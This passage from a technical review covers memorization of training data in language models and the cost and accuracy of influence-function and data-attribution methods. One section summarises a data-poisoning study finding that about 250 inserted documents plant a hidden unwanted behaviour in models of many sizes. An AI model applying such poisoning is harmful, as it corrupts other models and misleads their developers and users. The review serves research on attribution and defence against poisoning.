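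During training, the team inserted long excerpts from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books, between 1 and 128 times each. They then gave the models the beginning of each excerpt and compared the next 500 tokens the models generated with the original. Their measure, *Rouge-L*, is the length of the longest sequence of tokens that appears in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps, divided by the length of the original. Unrelated Gutenberg passages score about 0.18 because they share common words.

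The models reproduced almost nothing. The 70-billion-parameter model averaged 0.178 on excerpts that were never inserted and 0.188 on those inserted 128 times. Beginnings of up to 5,000 tokens made no difference.

Dilution may not fully explain this result, because the developers also trained Apertus specifically not to recite. They used *Goldfish loss*, which leaves about one token in fifty out of the loss, so the model never learns to predict that token from that passage. The choice of token depends on the 50 tokens before it, so exact copies of a passage always have the same gaps. If the model starts to recite the passage, it should go wrong at one of these gaps.

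*Positional Fragility in LLMs* (Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues, 2025) had used the same kind of insertions, on models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and a corpus of only 83 billion tokens. When given the first 50 tokens of an excerpt, the 8-billion-parameter model reproduced the next 8,000 tokens perfectly for 248 of the 500 excerpts that occurred 128 times. Among excerpts that occurred 8 times, it reproduced the next 50 tokens for two of 500. None of the models reproduced 50 tokens of any excerpt that occurred fewer than 8 times.

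The contrast with the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model is very large, but the two experiments differ in at least two ways: the Apertus corpus was about 180 times as large, and only Apertus used Goldfish loss. Nobody has trained a version of Apertus without Goldfish loss, so we cannot tell how much of the reduction comes from dilution in the larger corpus.

Repeating excerpts in training did leave one visible trace. When the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model always chose its most probable next token, it tended to fall into repetitive loops, but less so for excerpts that had appeared often in training. The share of distinct tokens in its continuations rose from 0.229 for excerpts that had never appeared to 0.313 for those that had appeared 128 times, compared with about 0.54 in the books themselves. The excerpts come from one collection, so the repeated exposure probably caused this rise.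 Comparing losses would be a more sensitive test for such traces, and the published models and excerpts make it possible.

Of 10,672 excerpts, Apertus recited 22 with a Rouge-L score of 0.7 or more, all from canonical works such as Shakespeare's plays, the Bible and the US Constitution. These works also occur many times elsewhere in the 15-trillion-token corpus, so the true number of copies was far higher than the number inserted. Hernández-Cano and colleagues explain that small formatting differences change which tokens Goldfish loss skips, so the model can learn from one version a token skipped in another.

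A later study, *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026), guarded against this problem. It also used Gutenberg excerpts, but its researchers first tested them on a model trained only on ordinary web text and discarded any it had already memorized. They sorted the rest into 12 groups of 2,810 excerpts, with 1 to 128 copies each, and balanced the groups by how difficult the excerpts were to predict. Balancing reduces differences between groups that simple randomization would leave to chance.

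Apertus also seems to contradict Hubble on timing. Among the excerpts the 70-billion-parameter model memorized most strongly, memorization was stronger for those from the first 9 trillion tokens than for those from the next 3 trillion. But the team used a different set of excerpts for each period, and one set may be easier to memorize than the other. Drawing both sets at random from one pool would have made the comparison much more informative.

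### Using the order of the data

Developers normally shuffle their documents before training, which randomly assigns each document to a point in the run. The model never trains on documents held out for validation. Lesci and colleagues used the random order and the held-out documents to measure memorization in the Pythia models without inserting any text into the training data.

Their method, *difference-in-differences*, comes from econometrics. Take a group of texts $g$ that the model read between two checkpoints. The researcher records how much the model's average loss on the group fell from the last checkpoint before that point to some later checkpoint $c$. Over the same period, the loss on held-out texts also fell, because the model was getting better at predicting text in general. The estimated memorization is the difference between these two reductions:

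$$\hat{\tau}_{g,c} = \big(\bar{L}_{\text{before}}(g) - \bar{L}_{c}(g)\big) - \big(\bar{L}_{\text{before}}(\text{held out}) - \bar{L}_{c}(\text{held out})\big).$$

Suppose, as an invented example, that the loss falls from 3.00 to 2.80 on the group and from 3.05 to 2.91 on the held-out texts. The reductions are 0.20 and 0.14, so training on the group accounts for a reduction of 0.06. Comparing only the final losses would have given 0.11, because the group was slightly easier from the start, with a loss 0.05 lower.

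The method assumes that the loss on both sets would have changed by the same amount if the model had trained on neither. This is weaker than assuming that the two sets are equally difficult, an assumption that can fail when, for example, a developer removes duplicates from the training data but not from the validation data. The method also assumes that a text has no effect on the model before the model trains on it. Near-duplicates elsewhere in the corpus could violate that assumption, and Lesci and colleagues used the deduplicated versions of Pythia partly for this reason.

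They evaluated about 14,300 training sequences and 2,000 held-out ones at 96 points during the first pass through the data. Every group of training sequences showed some memorization immediately after the model read it. The effect was strongest early in training and followed the learning rate. Memorization of each group then faded for about 25,000 training steps, or some 52 billion tokens, before levelling off. Larger models had stronger and longer-lasting memorization, while the smallest, with 70 million parameters, showed no lasting memorization.

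By the end of the first pass, the effect was no longer statistically significant for many groups, and it was strongest for the groups the model had trained on most recently. Lesci and colleagues suggest that a high learning rate early in training makes the model learn each batch strongly and then overwrite it with the next, while the smaller updates near the end preserve more. This fits the Hubble results on timing, in a setting where each text normally occurred only once. Because each group contributed only about 100 sequences, an effect that isn't statistically significant may still be above zero.

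The method measures memorization in one finished model, whereas retraining averages over many runs of the same design. It also works for ordinary documents already in the corpus, though it gives only averages over groups of documents. But it needs checkpoints and the exact order of the data, which few developers publish.

### Dilution and the near-constant number

One large experiment appears to contradict dilution. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, inserted documents designed to give a model a hidden unwanted behaviour. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on compute-optimal corpora of about 6 to 260 billion tokens. In every model, 250 documents were enough to produce the behaviour, and it was about equally strong. These documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training data for the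 smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest, so the effect seemed to depend on their number and hardly at all on their share.

In Hubble, by contrast, the same number of copies had less effect in a larger corpus. The most obvious difference is that Hubble enlarged the corpus but not the model, whereas Souly and colleagues enlarged both together. Larger models memorize more from the same number of copies, as Hubble also found, and this could roughly cancel out the dilution from a larger corpus. Souly and colleagues suggest much the same explanation, but it is still an interpretation, since neither study measured the two effects separately and showed that they cancel.

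The existing Hubble models would allow a closer comparison. Two of them, the 1-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens and the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion, each used about four times the compute-optimal amount of data. If model size offsets dilution, these two should have memorized the inserted texts about equally well.

However, model size cannot be the whole explanation. Souly and colleagues also trained their models with 600 million and 2 billion parameters on half and on double the compute-optimal amount of data. The corpus size for each model therefore varied fourfold, close to the fivefold change in Hubble, yet the inserted documents were still about equally effective.

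A second possible explanation is that the two studies measured different parts of the same curve. In Hubble's 8-billion-parameter model, the loss attack identified texts with 64 copies almost perfectly and texts with 256 copies perfectly, even in the larger corpus. The attack could hardly do better in a smaller corpus at those counts, so it would not reveal dilution. The effect of corpus size is visible only at lower counts, where memorization is partial. Souly and colleagues' models with 250 documents all ended far above the threshold for success, so a moderate loss of strength may likewise have made little difference in their experiment.

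The two studies also measured different things. Souly and colleagues' documents all taught the model one simple behaviour, so each document reinforced the others. Most of the Hubble tests check whether the model learned the wording or details of one particular text. A model may need many more exposures to store a specific identifier than to pick up a general response, and the number needed may grow with the corpus for identifiers but stay constant for general responses. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) gives some theoretical support for more than one rule, because the scaling exponents in its simplified mathematical model differ between regimes.

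These explanations are compatible, and the published results don't show how much each contributes. To separate them, researchers would have to vary model size and corpus size independently, test enough different numbers of copies to find where each effect first appears, and test both simple behaviours and specific texts in the same models. Until then, neither result supports a general rule for how many copies of a document it takes to measurably affect a frontier model.

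## How do influence functions avoid retraining, and what do they cost at scale?

The designs in the previous section need only one or two training runs, but they mostly give averages over groups of texts. An *influence function* gives a separate estimate for any pair of texts, using a single trained model. It is a formula from statistics that estimates how the model would change if one training text counted slightly more or less.

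### The formula

The *gradient* of the loss on a text is a list of the rates at which the loss rises as each parameter increases, so training lowers the loss by moving the parameters a small step in the opposite direction. The *Hessian* is a table whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which gradient entry $i$ rises as parameter $j$ increases. It measures the curvature of the loss. In a direction of high curvature, a small move away from the trained parameters makes the loss on the training data much worse.

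Let $J(\theta)$ be the average loss over $N$ training texts, and suppose training has found the parameters $\theta^*$ where $J$ is lowest. The gradient of $J$ is zero there. Now give one training text $z_m$ an extra weight $\epsilon$, so that training minimizes $J(\theta) + \epsilon L(z_m, \theta)$, where $L$ is the loss on a single text. The lowest point moves by a small amount $\Delta$. Near $\theta^*$, the gradient of $J$ is approximately $H\Delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian, and the total gradient must be zero at the new lowest point:

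$$H\Delta + \epsilon\, g_m = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta = -\epsilon\, H^{-1} g_m.$$

Here $g_m$ is the gradient of the loss on $z_m$. To find the effect on another text $z_q$, called the *query*, we multiply the change in each parameter by the matching entry of the query's gradient $g_q$ and add up the results:

$$\text{change in loss on } z_q \approx -\epsilon\; g_q^{\top} H^{-1} g_m.$$

Adding a copy of the text corresponds to $\epsilon = 1/N$, and removing a copy corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/N$. The influence is the query gradient times the inverse Hessian times the training gradient. If this product is positive, the training text helps the model predict the query, and removing it should raise the query's loss.

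In an invented example, a model with two parameters predicts the temperature $a$ for every day in a city and $b$ for every day on a nearby mountain. Its loss is half the squared error, so training sets $a$ and $b$ to the average reading from each place. There are 90 readings from the city and 10 from the mountain. The Hessian has 0.9 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, because 90 percent of the readings depend on $a$ and 10 percent on $b$.

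We remove one reading that is 3 degrees above the average for its location and has a gradient of −3. The query is a new reading from the same location that is 2 degrees above the average and has a gradient of −2.

| | City | Mountain |
|---|---|---|
| Hessian entry | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Estimated change in prediction | −0.033 | −0.300 |
| Actual change after refitting | −0.034 | −0.333 |
| Estimated change in query loss | +0.067 | +0.600 |
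| Actual change after refitting | +0.068 | +0.722 |

The gradients are the same in both locations, but the inverse Hessian gives the mountain reading nine times the estimated influence because so few other readings determine $b$. The estimate is nearly exact for the city but too low for the mountain, where removing one reading in ten is not a small change.

### A small change to the finished model

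This derivation assumes that the loss has a unique minimum and that training reaches it. Neither assumption holds for language models, as Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) explain in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. A large network has many equally good sets of parameters, and developers stop training before the loss reaches its minimum because continuing would be expensive and would cause overfitting. The Hessian can then have negative curvature in some directions and zero curvature in others, and it may not have an inverse.

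In practice, researchers replace $H$ with $G + \lambda I$. The *Gauss-Newton Hessian* $G$ approximates the curvature by treating the network's outputs as linear in its parameters, which rules out negative curvature. The *damping* term $\lambda I$ adds a small amount of curvature in every direction, so the inverse always exists.

This replacement changes the question that the formula answers. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) showed that the new formula describes the *proximal Bregman response*, the change in the parameters that minimize

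$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i(\theta, \theta^s) + \epsilon L(z_m, \theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert \theta - \theta^s \rVert^2$$

as $\epsilon$ moves slightly away from zero. Here $\theta^s$ stands for the parameters at the end of training, whether or not they are optimal. The first term penalizes changes in the model's outputs on the training texts, using a measure of distance called a Bregman divergence. The second gives $z_m$ its extra weight, and the third keeps the parameters close to their trained values. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the damped formula in the same way, as an exact influence for a different object and not as an approximation to the original one.

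The formula therefore estimates the effect of adjusting the finished model to fit one text slightly better or worse while keeping its other predictions nearly the same. The IN and OUT models in a retraining study, by contrast, can diverge early in training. Grosse and colleagues expect influence functions to miss large reorganizations of a network during training. They tested their estimates against the proximal Bregman response, so their tests do not show how closely the estimates match retraining.

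### Approximating the inverse Hessian

A model with $n$ parameters has a Hessian with $n^2$ entries, and inverting it directly takes on the order of $n^3$ operations. The largest model that Grosse and colleagues studied has 52 billion parameters, so its Hessian has $2.7 \times 10^{21}$ entries, far too many to store. Older methods avoid writing out the matrix by approximating the product $H^{-1}g_q$ iteratively. Each iteration takes at least as much computation as a gradient, and a single query often needs thousands of iterations. Before 2023, the largest models anyone had applied influence functions to were image models with 300 million parameters.

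Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called *EK-FAC* (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). It ignores interactions between layers, which leaves a separate block of $G$ for each layer. Suppose a layer multiplies $M$ inputs by a weight matrix to produce $P$ outputs. For one token, let $a$ be the list of inputs and $s$ the gradient with respect to the outputs. The gradient for the weight connecting an input to an output is the product of the matching entries of $a$ and $s$.

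The next approximation treats $a$ and $s$ as independent, so that the layer's block splits into two much smaller matrices:

$$G_\ell \approx A \otimes S, \qquad A = \mathbb{E}[a a^{\top}], \qquad S = \mathbb{E}[s s^{\top}].$$

The symbol $\otimes$ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of $A$ by every entry of $S$. The inverse of $A \otimes S$ is $A^{-1} \otimes S^{-1}$, so inverting the two small matrices is enough.

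EK-FAC then corrects some of the error from assuming independence. The matrices $A$ and $S$ define directions, called eigenvectors, in which the layer's weights can change. EK-FAC keeps these directions but measures the curvature along each one directly, as an average squared gradient. To apply the inverse, it rewrites a gradient in terms of these directions, divides each component by its curvature plus $\lambda$, and converts the result back.

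For example, a layer with 4,000 inputs and 16,000 outputs has 64 million weights, and its exact block would have about $4 \times 10^{15}$ entries. EK-FAC stores 16 million numbers for the directions from $A$, 256 million for those from $S$ and 64 million curvatures. The total of 336 million is about five times the number of weights. For their largest models, Grosse and colleagues saved more memory by splitting the matrices within each layer into blocks.

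"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" applied the method to models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters, but only to the *feedforward* layers, which process each token separately and contain most of the parameters. It treated the *attention* layers, which combine information from different tokens, as fixed, so its results omit any influence through those layers. EK-FAC had to be fitted only once for each model, and each new query then took just a few matrix multiplications per layer.

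Because the approximation keeps layers separate, the influence of a training text is the sum of contributions from each layer. Researchers can also divide the influence among the text's tokens, but this division is harder to interpret because the gradient at each token also depends on the text before and after it.

### A gradient for every training text

Even if the inverse Hessian takes little compute, the formula still needs the gradient $g_m$ of every training text. Calculating these gradients takes as much compute per token as training. For a model trained for one epoch, searching the whole corpus therefore takes about as much compute as the original training run, which would cost roughly $700,000 for GPT-3 at the prices used earlier. Running a separate search for each of 100 queries would cost as much as Zhang and colleagues' 400-model design.

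Grosse and colleagues tried two ways to reduce this computation. One was to calculate gradients only for training sequences that share words with the query. They used *TF-IDF*, a standard search-engine score that counts shared tokens and gives more weight to rare ones, and kept the 10,000 highest-scoring sequences for each query. This filter takes little compute, but it can exclude training texts that express the same idea as the query in different words, so it is poorly suited to testing the conjecture that such texts are influential in larger models.

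Their other method, *query batching*, computes each training gradient once and compares it with many queries before discarding it. This requires keeping all the query gradients in memory. Full-sized gradients would not fit, so after multiplying each query gradient by the approximate inverse Hessian, the researchers replaced each layer's matrix with the product of two thin matrices of rank 32. In the example layer, this reduces 64 million numbers to 640,000. The error was negligible, and memory could hold hundreds of queries. Even so, Grosse and colleagues could search only a fraction of the training corpus, so they probably missed some of the most influential sequences.

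Query batching works only for queries known before the search starts. To answer later queries without another pass through the corpus, a researcher has to store the training gradients. At two bytes per number, one gradient of an 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 gigabytes. A corpus of one trillion tokens contains about 488 million sequences of 2,048 tokens. Storing one gradient for each sequence would take about 7.8 million terabytes.

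*Random projection* makes storage possible. It multiplies each gradient by a fixed random matrix to produce a much shorter list, and the products between short lists approximate the products between the original gradients. If each sequence keeps 65,536 numbers of two bytes each, the trillion-token corpus needs

$$\frac{10^{12}}{2{,}048} \times 65{,}536 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 6.4 \times 10^{13} \text{ bytes},$$

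or about 64 terabytes. Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, put the price of cloud storage at about 3 cents per terabyte per hour, which comes to roughly $1,400 a month for this index. Computing the gradients in the first place would cost about $108,000 for an 8-billion-parameter model, at the same chip price as before.

### LoGra and TrackStar

Choe and colleagues calculate that ordinary random projection would need a 128-terabyte matrix to reduce a gradient of 8 billion numbers to about 4,000. Their method, *LoGra*, uses the fact that each layer's gradient is built from the inputs $a$ and the output gradients $s$. It shortens each of these two lists with its own small random matrix, multiplies the shortened lists together, and sums the results over the tokens. This produces a compressed gradient without forming the full one, and the small matrices take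 up only about one gigabyte.

Choe and colleagues used LoGra with Llama3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model, and one billion tokens of web text. They estimated that EK-FAC, which recomputes the training gradients for each small batch of queries, would take 11,300 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip to compare this text with 256 queries. At the speeds they measured, LoGra takes about 59 hours to compute and store the gradients and less than two hours to compare them with the queries. The stored gradients took up 3.5 terabytes, so a trillion tokens would need 3,500 terabytes at the same level of compression. This is far more than the 64 terabytes above because LoGra kept many more numbers per token.

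Storage was the main limit on how much text they could search. They had no access to Llama 3's training data, so they searched OpenWebText, a public corpus they assumed overlapped with it. For text Meta did not train on, the score estimates the effect of adding it, since there is nothing to remove.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, searched an entire training corpus. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model for two epochs on C4, which by their count has 365 million passages and 160 billion tokens. Their method, *TrackStar*, has five steps:

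1. Compute the gradient of the loss on a passage for all the model's parameters except those that convert tokens into numbers at the input.
2. Divide each entry by its typical size, which the training software has already recorded, so that a few parameters with large gradients don't dominate.
3. Group the layers into eight blocks, separate the attention weights from the feedforward weights, and project each of the 16 resulting matrices to 64 by 64 numbers. This gives 65,536 numbers per passage.
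4. Correct these numbers with an approximate inverse Hessian, calculated separately for each of the 16 parts.
5. Scale the list to length 1 and multiply it by the query's list, entry by entry, to get the score.

The researchers adapted the fourth step to their queries, 5,415 factual prompts that followed a limited set of templates. The approximate Hessian combines gradients from the training passages with gradients from the queries. This reduces the weight of features the queries share, so the search doesn't just return passages that resemble the templates.

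TrackStar compared every query with all 365 million passages, without filtering them by shared words. The index took up 87 terabytes (in binary units), which implies four bytes per number. One pass over the corpus took about $7.7 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP by the $6ND$ rule, or about one-fortieth of GPT-3's training compute.

Chang and colleagues stored no more than 65,536 numbers per passage because of memory limits. Results had begun to level off at that size for their models with 154 million and one billion parameters, but were still improving for the 8-billion-parameter model. Larger models may therefore need more storage for each passage as well as more computation.

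Without the scaling in TrackStar's last step, long and irrelevant passages often ranked highest because their gradients were large. Choe and colleagues used a similar correction for the same reason. The scaled score measures similarity between −1 and 1, so it can rank training passages but doesn't estimate how much any of them changed the loss. A researcher who wants the size of the effect, as in a counterfactual memorization study, would have to estimate it separately.

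*Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) avoids computing most of the gradients. It computes influence scores for a sample of texts, then trains a small language model to give similar numerical summaries to texts with high mutual influence. With a 4-billion-parameter model as the target, the method scored new texts about 35 times faster than LoGra. But it performs much worse on kinds of text missing from the sample, and its scores leave out the inverse Hessian. It would suit a first search through a familiar corpus better than a search for unexpected influence.

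### Following the training run

All the methods above use gradients from the finished model, so they give the same score to a text whether it appeared early or late in training. They can also underestimate the influence of text that the model learned well. Chang and colleagues suspect that this affects very common facts, because the model learns them early and their gradients are small by the end of training.

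*Unrolled differentiation* follows a text's effect through each training step. Suppose a text appears once, at step $k$, in a batch of $B$ texts. Increasing its weight by $\epsilon$ shifts the parameters at that step by $-\epsilon\,\eta_k g_m/B$, where $\eta_k$ is the learning rate. Every later step $j$ multiplies the shift by approximately $I - \eta_j H_j$, so after $T$ steps the shift is

$$\Delta_T \approx -\frac{\epsilon\,\eta_k}{B}\,(I - \eta_{T-1} H_{T-1}) \cdots (I - \eta_{k+1} H_{k+1})\, g_m.$$

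With one parameter, a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 1, each later step keeps 90 percent of the shift, so 12 percent remains after 20 more steps. This kind of forgetting could help explain why the Hubble models retained nothing measurable from texts inserted only in the first quarter of training. An influence function computed from the finished model cannot represent this forgetting.

Calculating the product exactly requires the model's state at every step, which takes too much memory for a large model. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) reduced this requirement in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* with SOURCE, a method that divides training into a few segments and treats the gradients and the Hessian as constant within each one. Their experiments used six checkpoints and approximated the Hessians with EK-FAC.

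To see how this relates to the influence formula, suppose a text has a constant extra weight $\epsilon$ throughout a segment of $K$ steps. The shifts from the individual steps add up to

$$\Delta = -\epsilon\,\big(I - (I - \eta H)^K\big) H^{-1} g_m.$$

As $K$ grows, the term $(I - \eta H)^K$ shrinks towards zero in directions of positive curvature, and the formula becomes the ordinary influence function. In a shorter run, the fraction of the full shift that has occurred depends on the curvature. In a direction where $\eta H$ is 0.1, 20 steps produce 88 percent of the full shift, but where it is 0.001, they produce only 2 percent. The ordinary formula assumes the full shift in both cases, so it exaggerates changes in directions where training has had little effect. SOURCE can also treat separate stages of training, such as pretraining and fine-tuning, as different segments.

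Ilyas and Engstrom's method, *MAGIC*, calculates the exact effect of a small change in a training text's weight. It starts from the query's loss and works backwards through the training run, finding how the loss depends on the model's state at each step and on the weight of each text in that step's batch. To avoid storing every state, MAGIC uses an algorithm called *REPLAY*, which saves some checkpoints and reconstructs the states between them by repeating the training steps (*GUILD*, 2026).

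MAGIC describes one particular run, so estimating counterfactual influence with it would mean repeating the calculation for several runs. The training procedure must also be *smooth*, meaning that small changes in the weights given to training texts have regular, predictable effects. Many standard procedures are not smooth, so researchers may have to modify them before using MAGIC.

Each backward calculation covers all the training texts but only one query, so 100 separate queries require 100 backward calculations, each involving at least as much computation as the training run. For a study with hundreds of queries, MAGIC can therefore require more computation than Zhang and colleagues' random-subset design, which gives estimates for every query at once. A researcher can combine several queries into one average, but the result then doesn't show which training texts influenced which query.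 *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) proposes a way to recover the results for many queries together.

Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, calculate each text's contribution while the model trains. The *Shapley value*, from game theory, divides a group's success among its members by averaging what each member adds to every possible smaller group. Applying it directly to training data would require retraining on every possible subset. *In-Run Data Shapley* instead estimates how much each text in a batch improves the model's loss on a query at that step, and adds up these estimates over the run. In the simplest version, a text's contribution at each step is the learning rate times the dot product of the text's loss gradient and the query's loss gradient.

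The most efficient version adds almost nothing to the running time, but *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) points out that the queries must be available before training starts. A developer can therefore use the method to track contributions to a fixed test set, but not to investigate an unexpected output after the model is released. The method also adds up immediate improvements without accounting for whether later training reinforces or erases them.

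The original method assumes *stochastic gradient descent*, in which each training step follows the gradient directly. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) extends it to Adam, a common algorithm that rescales the gradient using a record of earlier steps.

### The largest runs so far

Two software libraries from 2026 make many of these methods available to other researchers. One of them, *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), provides the first open-source versions of MAGIC, SOURCE and TrackStar. It can store compressed gradients for later queries, or compare each training text's gradient with a fixed set of queries and then discard it. The second option takes little storage and needs no compression, but any new query requires another pass through the data.

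Bergson also offers a faster way to run MAGIC. For a training run of $N$ steps, the original algorithm's computation grows with $N \log N$, and the number of checkpoints it keeps grows with $\log N$. In Quirke and colleagues' version, computation grows in proportion to $N$, but the number of checkpoints grows with $\sqrt{N}$, so a run of 10,000 steps requires on the order of 100.

The earlier paper *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) did this kind of backward calculation for models with up to 2 billion parameters. Quirke and colleagues used MAGIC on a 7-billion-parameter model that they fine-tuned on 130 million tokens about biology. They reduced the computation by training only small added matrices (*LoRA*) and by combining all the test questions into a single query. Their result covers only this short fine-tuning run, not the model's original training. For open-weight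 models published without intermediate checkpoints, such as Llama, outsiders can use MAGIC and SOURCE only on their own fine-tuning.

*dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) extended gradient methods to much larger models. Its library can store a layer's gradient as the separate lists $a$ and $s$ for each token instead of multiplying them into a full matrix. For the example layer and a 512-token text, this takes about 10 million numbers instead of 64 million. The full matrix can be more efficient for longer texts, so the library estimates which option is more efficient for each layer and operation and uses that one. On average, it processed text 3.2 times as fast as the fastest competing library.

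The largest model tested had 110 billion parameters and ran on four Nvidia H200 chips, but the test covered only 512 training sequences of 512 tokens, or about 262,000 tokens. It shows that EK-FAC can run on a model of that size, but not that anyone has searched such a model's training corpus.

| Study | Largest model | Text searched | Treatment of gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | 52 billion parameters | Part of the pretraining corpus | Computed for batches of queries |
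| Choe and colleagues | 8 billion | 1 billion tokens of public web text | Stored in 3.5 terabytes |
| Chang and colleagues | 8 billion | Whole corpus, 160 billion tokens | Stored in 87 terabytes |
| Quirke and colleagues, using MAGIC | 7 billion | 130 million tokens of fine-tuning data | Calculated backwards through training |
| Liu and colleagues, using dattri-LLM | 110 billion | 262,000 tokens | Speed and memory test |

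Chang and colleagues' search is the only one in the table that covers a whole pretraining corpus. For a typical frontier model of 2026, one gradient pass over all the training data would use about as much compute as the training run and cost roughly $220 million at the prices used earlier. That is a hundredth of the cost of the random-subset study, but still too much for most researchers. Searching a random 1 percent of the corpus would cost about $2.2 million. This smaller search could show which kinds of text tend to be influential, but it would probably miss the one or two documents that matter most for a particular query.

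A developer could also record compressed gradients during training, when they are computed anyway. The dattri-LLM library supports this without changes to the training code. However, the standard influence formula requires every gradient to come from the finished model, and these come from a model that is still changing. They would better suit methods that track the model through training. The developer would also have to set up the recording before training begins.

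## Do influence estimates agree with retraining?

Researchers use influence estimates because retraining is usually too expensive, so they check the estimates on models small enough to retrain. Some use the influence scores to predict the losses of retrained models. Some check whether the highest-scoring training texts include those known to have taught the model something. Others remove or suppress the highest-scoring texts, retrain the model and measure how its behaviour changes. A method can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

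### Predicting the losses of retrained models

Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, compared seven attribution methods on language models using the linear datamodeling score (LDS). Their own method, also called STRIDE, works with a model's *activations*, the numbers that pass from layer to layer, instead of parameter gradients. It first draws many overlapping subsets of the corpus. For each subset, it trains a small correction to the finished model's activations that improves predictions on that subset and changes other predictions as little as possible. It then applies each correction in turn, records the change in the query's loss, and solves

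$$\min_w \; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert y - Mw \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_1.$$

Here $y_k$ is the change in loss under correction $k$, $M_{ki}$ is 1 if subset $k$ contains text $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_i$ is the estimated influence of text $i$. The last term pushes most of the influence estimates to zero. Without it the problem would have no unique solution, since the largest setting has only 1,000 subsets for about 11.4 million texts. STRIDE typically gives about 55 texts per query a non-zero influence estimate.

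For the comparison, Dagli and colleagues used models of four sizes trained on 2.7 to 18.2 billion tokens. At each size, they drew 256 random subsets, each containing about 30 percent of the training text, and averaged the LDS over 500 unseen texts.

| Method | What it uses | 286M | 537M | 897M | 1.38B | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDS | the model's activations | 0.069 | 0.075 | 0.070 | 0.074 | 24 |
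| TF-IDF | shared words | 0.084 | 0.095 | 0.086 | 0.089 | 8 |
| GTE | a general text-similarity model | 0.101 | 0.113 | 0.103 | 0.128 | 3 |
| LoGra | compressed gradients | 0.113 | 0.127 | 0.114 | 0.114 | 52 |
| AirRep, as released | a similarity model trained on the effects of fine-tuning | 0.111 | 0.126 | 0.111 | – | 105 |
| AirRep, retrained | the same, adapted to these models | 0.141 | 0.159 | 0.144 | – | 116 |
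| STRIDE | activation corrections | 0.158 | 0.179 | 0.160 | 0.167 | 10 |

The running times for LoGra and AirRep are extrapolations, because neither was practical to run to completion on the largest model.

All the correlations are positive but very low. A correlation of 0.167 accounts for only about 3 percent of the variation in the ranking. LoGra, the only influence-function method in the table, scores slightly higher than counting shared words, but lower than GTE on the largest model. The gap between STRIDE and AirRep is small compared with the sampling error of a rank correlation over 256 models, which is about 0.06. Averaging over 500 texts reduces this error less than it otherwise would, because all the results use the same 256 subsets.

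Training noise could explain part of this. By Vary and colleagues' formula, even a perfect method would score only 0.167 if training randomness caused about 35 times as much variance as the choice of data. That ratio was 0.39 in their GPT-2 test, but it could be much higher here because random subsets of millions of texts are all very similar.

A more basic doubt is whether these results come from retraining at all. The paper defines the LDS by retraining, but it describes no training runs for the 256 subset models. By the $6ND$ rule, retraining the largest model on all its subsets would take about $1.2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, or some 18 months on one H100 at 25 percent of its peak speed. Dagli and colleagues report using a machine with a single H100. Their appendix also presents tests on small image and tabular classifiers as the setting "where direct counterfactual validation is computationally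 feasible". If the reference losses came from a method that takes less compute than retraining, the table measures agreement with that method instead.

In a further check in the same paper, Dagli and colleagues compared one training step on the top-ranked texts with one on random texts. The difference in log-probability per token was at most 0.013, and its sign varied. They count negative values as successes, but under their printed formula a negative value would mean the random texts helped more.

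*GRASP* (Min, Chen and Li, 2026) used a 50-million-parameter model, small enough to retrain many times, and predicted how well it would do on five sets of questions after training on different subsets of a 10-billion-token pool. The average rank correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.05 for BM25 (a standard keyword-search formula), 0.12 for TRAK, and 0.17 for TracIn, which compares gradients without correcting for curvature. This is independent evidence that the usual methods predict retraining only weakly.

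### Does following the training run help?

Ordinary influence functions assume that training has converged, but language models aren't trained to convergence. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) write in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that current estimates are sensitive to the choice of query and that the irregular shape of the loss causes errors. They cite *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2021) and *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*.

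Methods that follow a text's effect through each training step don't assume that training has converged. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured how accurate they are. Their reference experiment removes one text from one training step and repeats the rest of the run exactly. If $\theta_T$ are the original final parameters and $\theta'_T$ the new ones, the true effect on a validation text $z$ is

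$$L(z, \theta'_T) - L(z, \theta_T).$$

Deng and colleagues found that the largest avoidable error came from the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates. Most existing formulas assume stochastic gradient descent, but most developers use AdamW. The team derived a formula for AdamW and compared the rank correlations.

| Training | Learning rate | Formula for gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
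|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, further training on Wikipedia text | $10^{-4}$ | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| | $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.43 | 0.83 |
| | $10^{-5}$ | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, fine-tuned on instructions | $6 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.16 | 0.28 |
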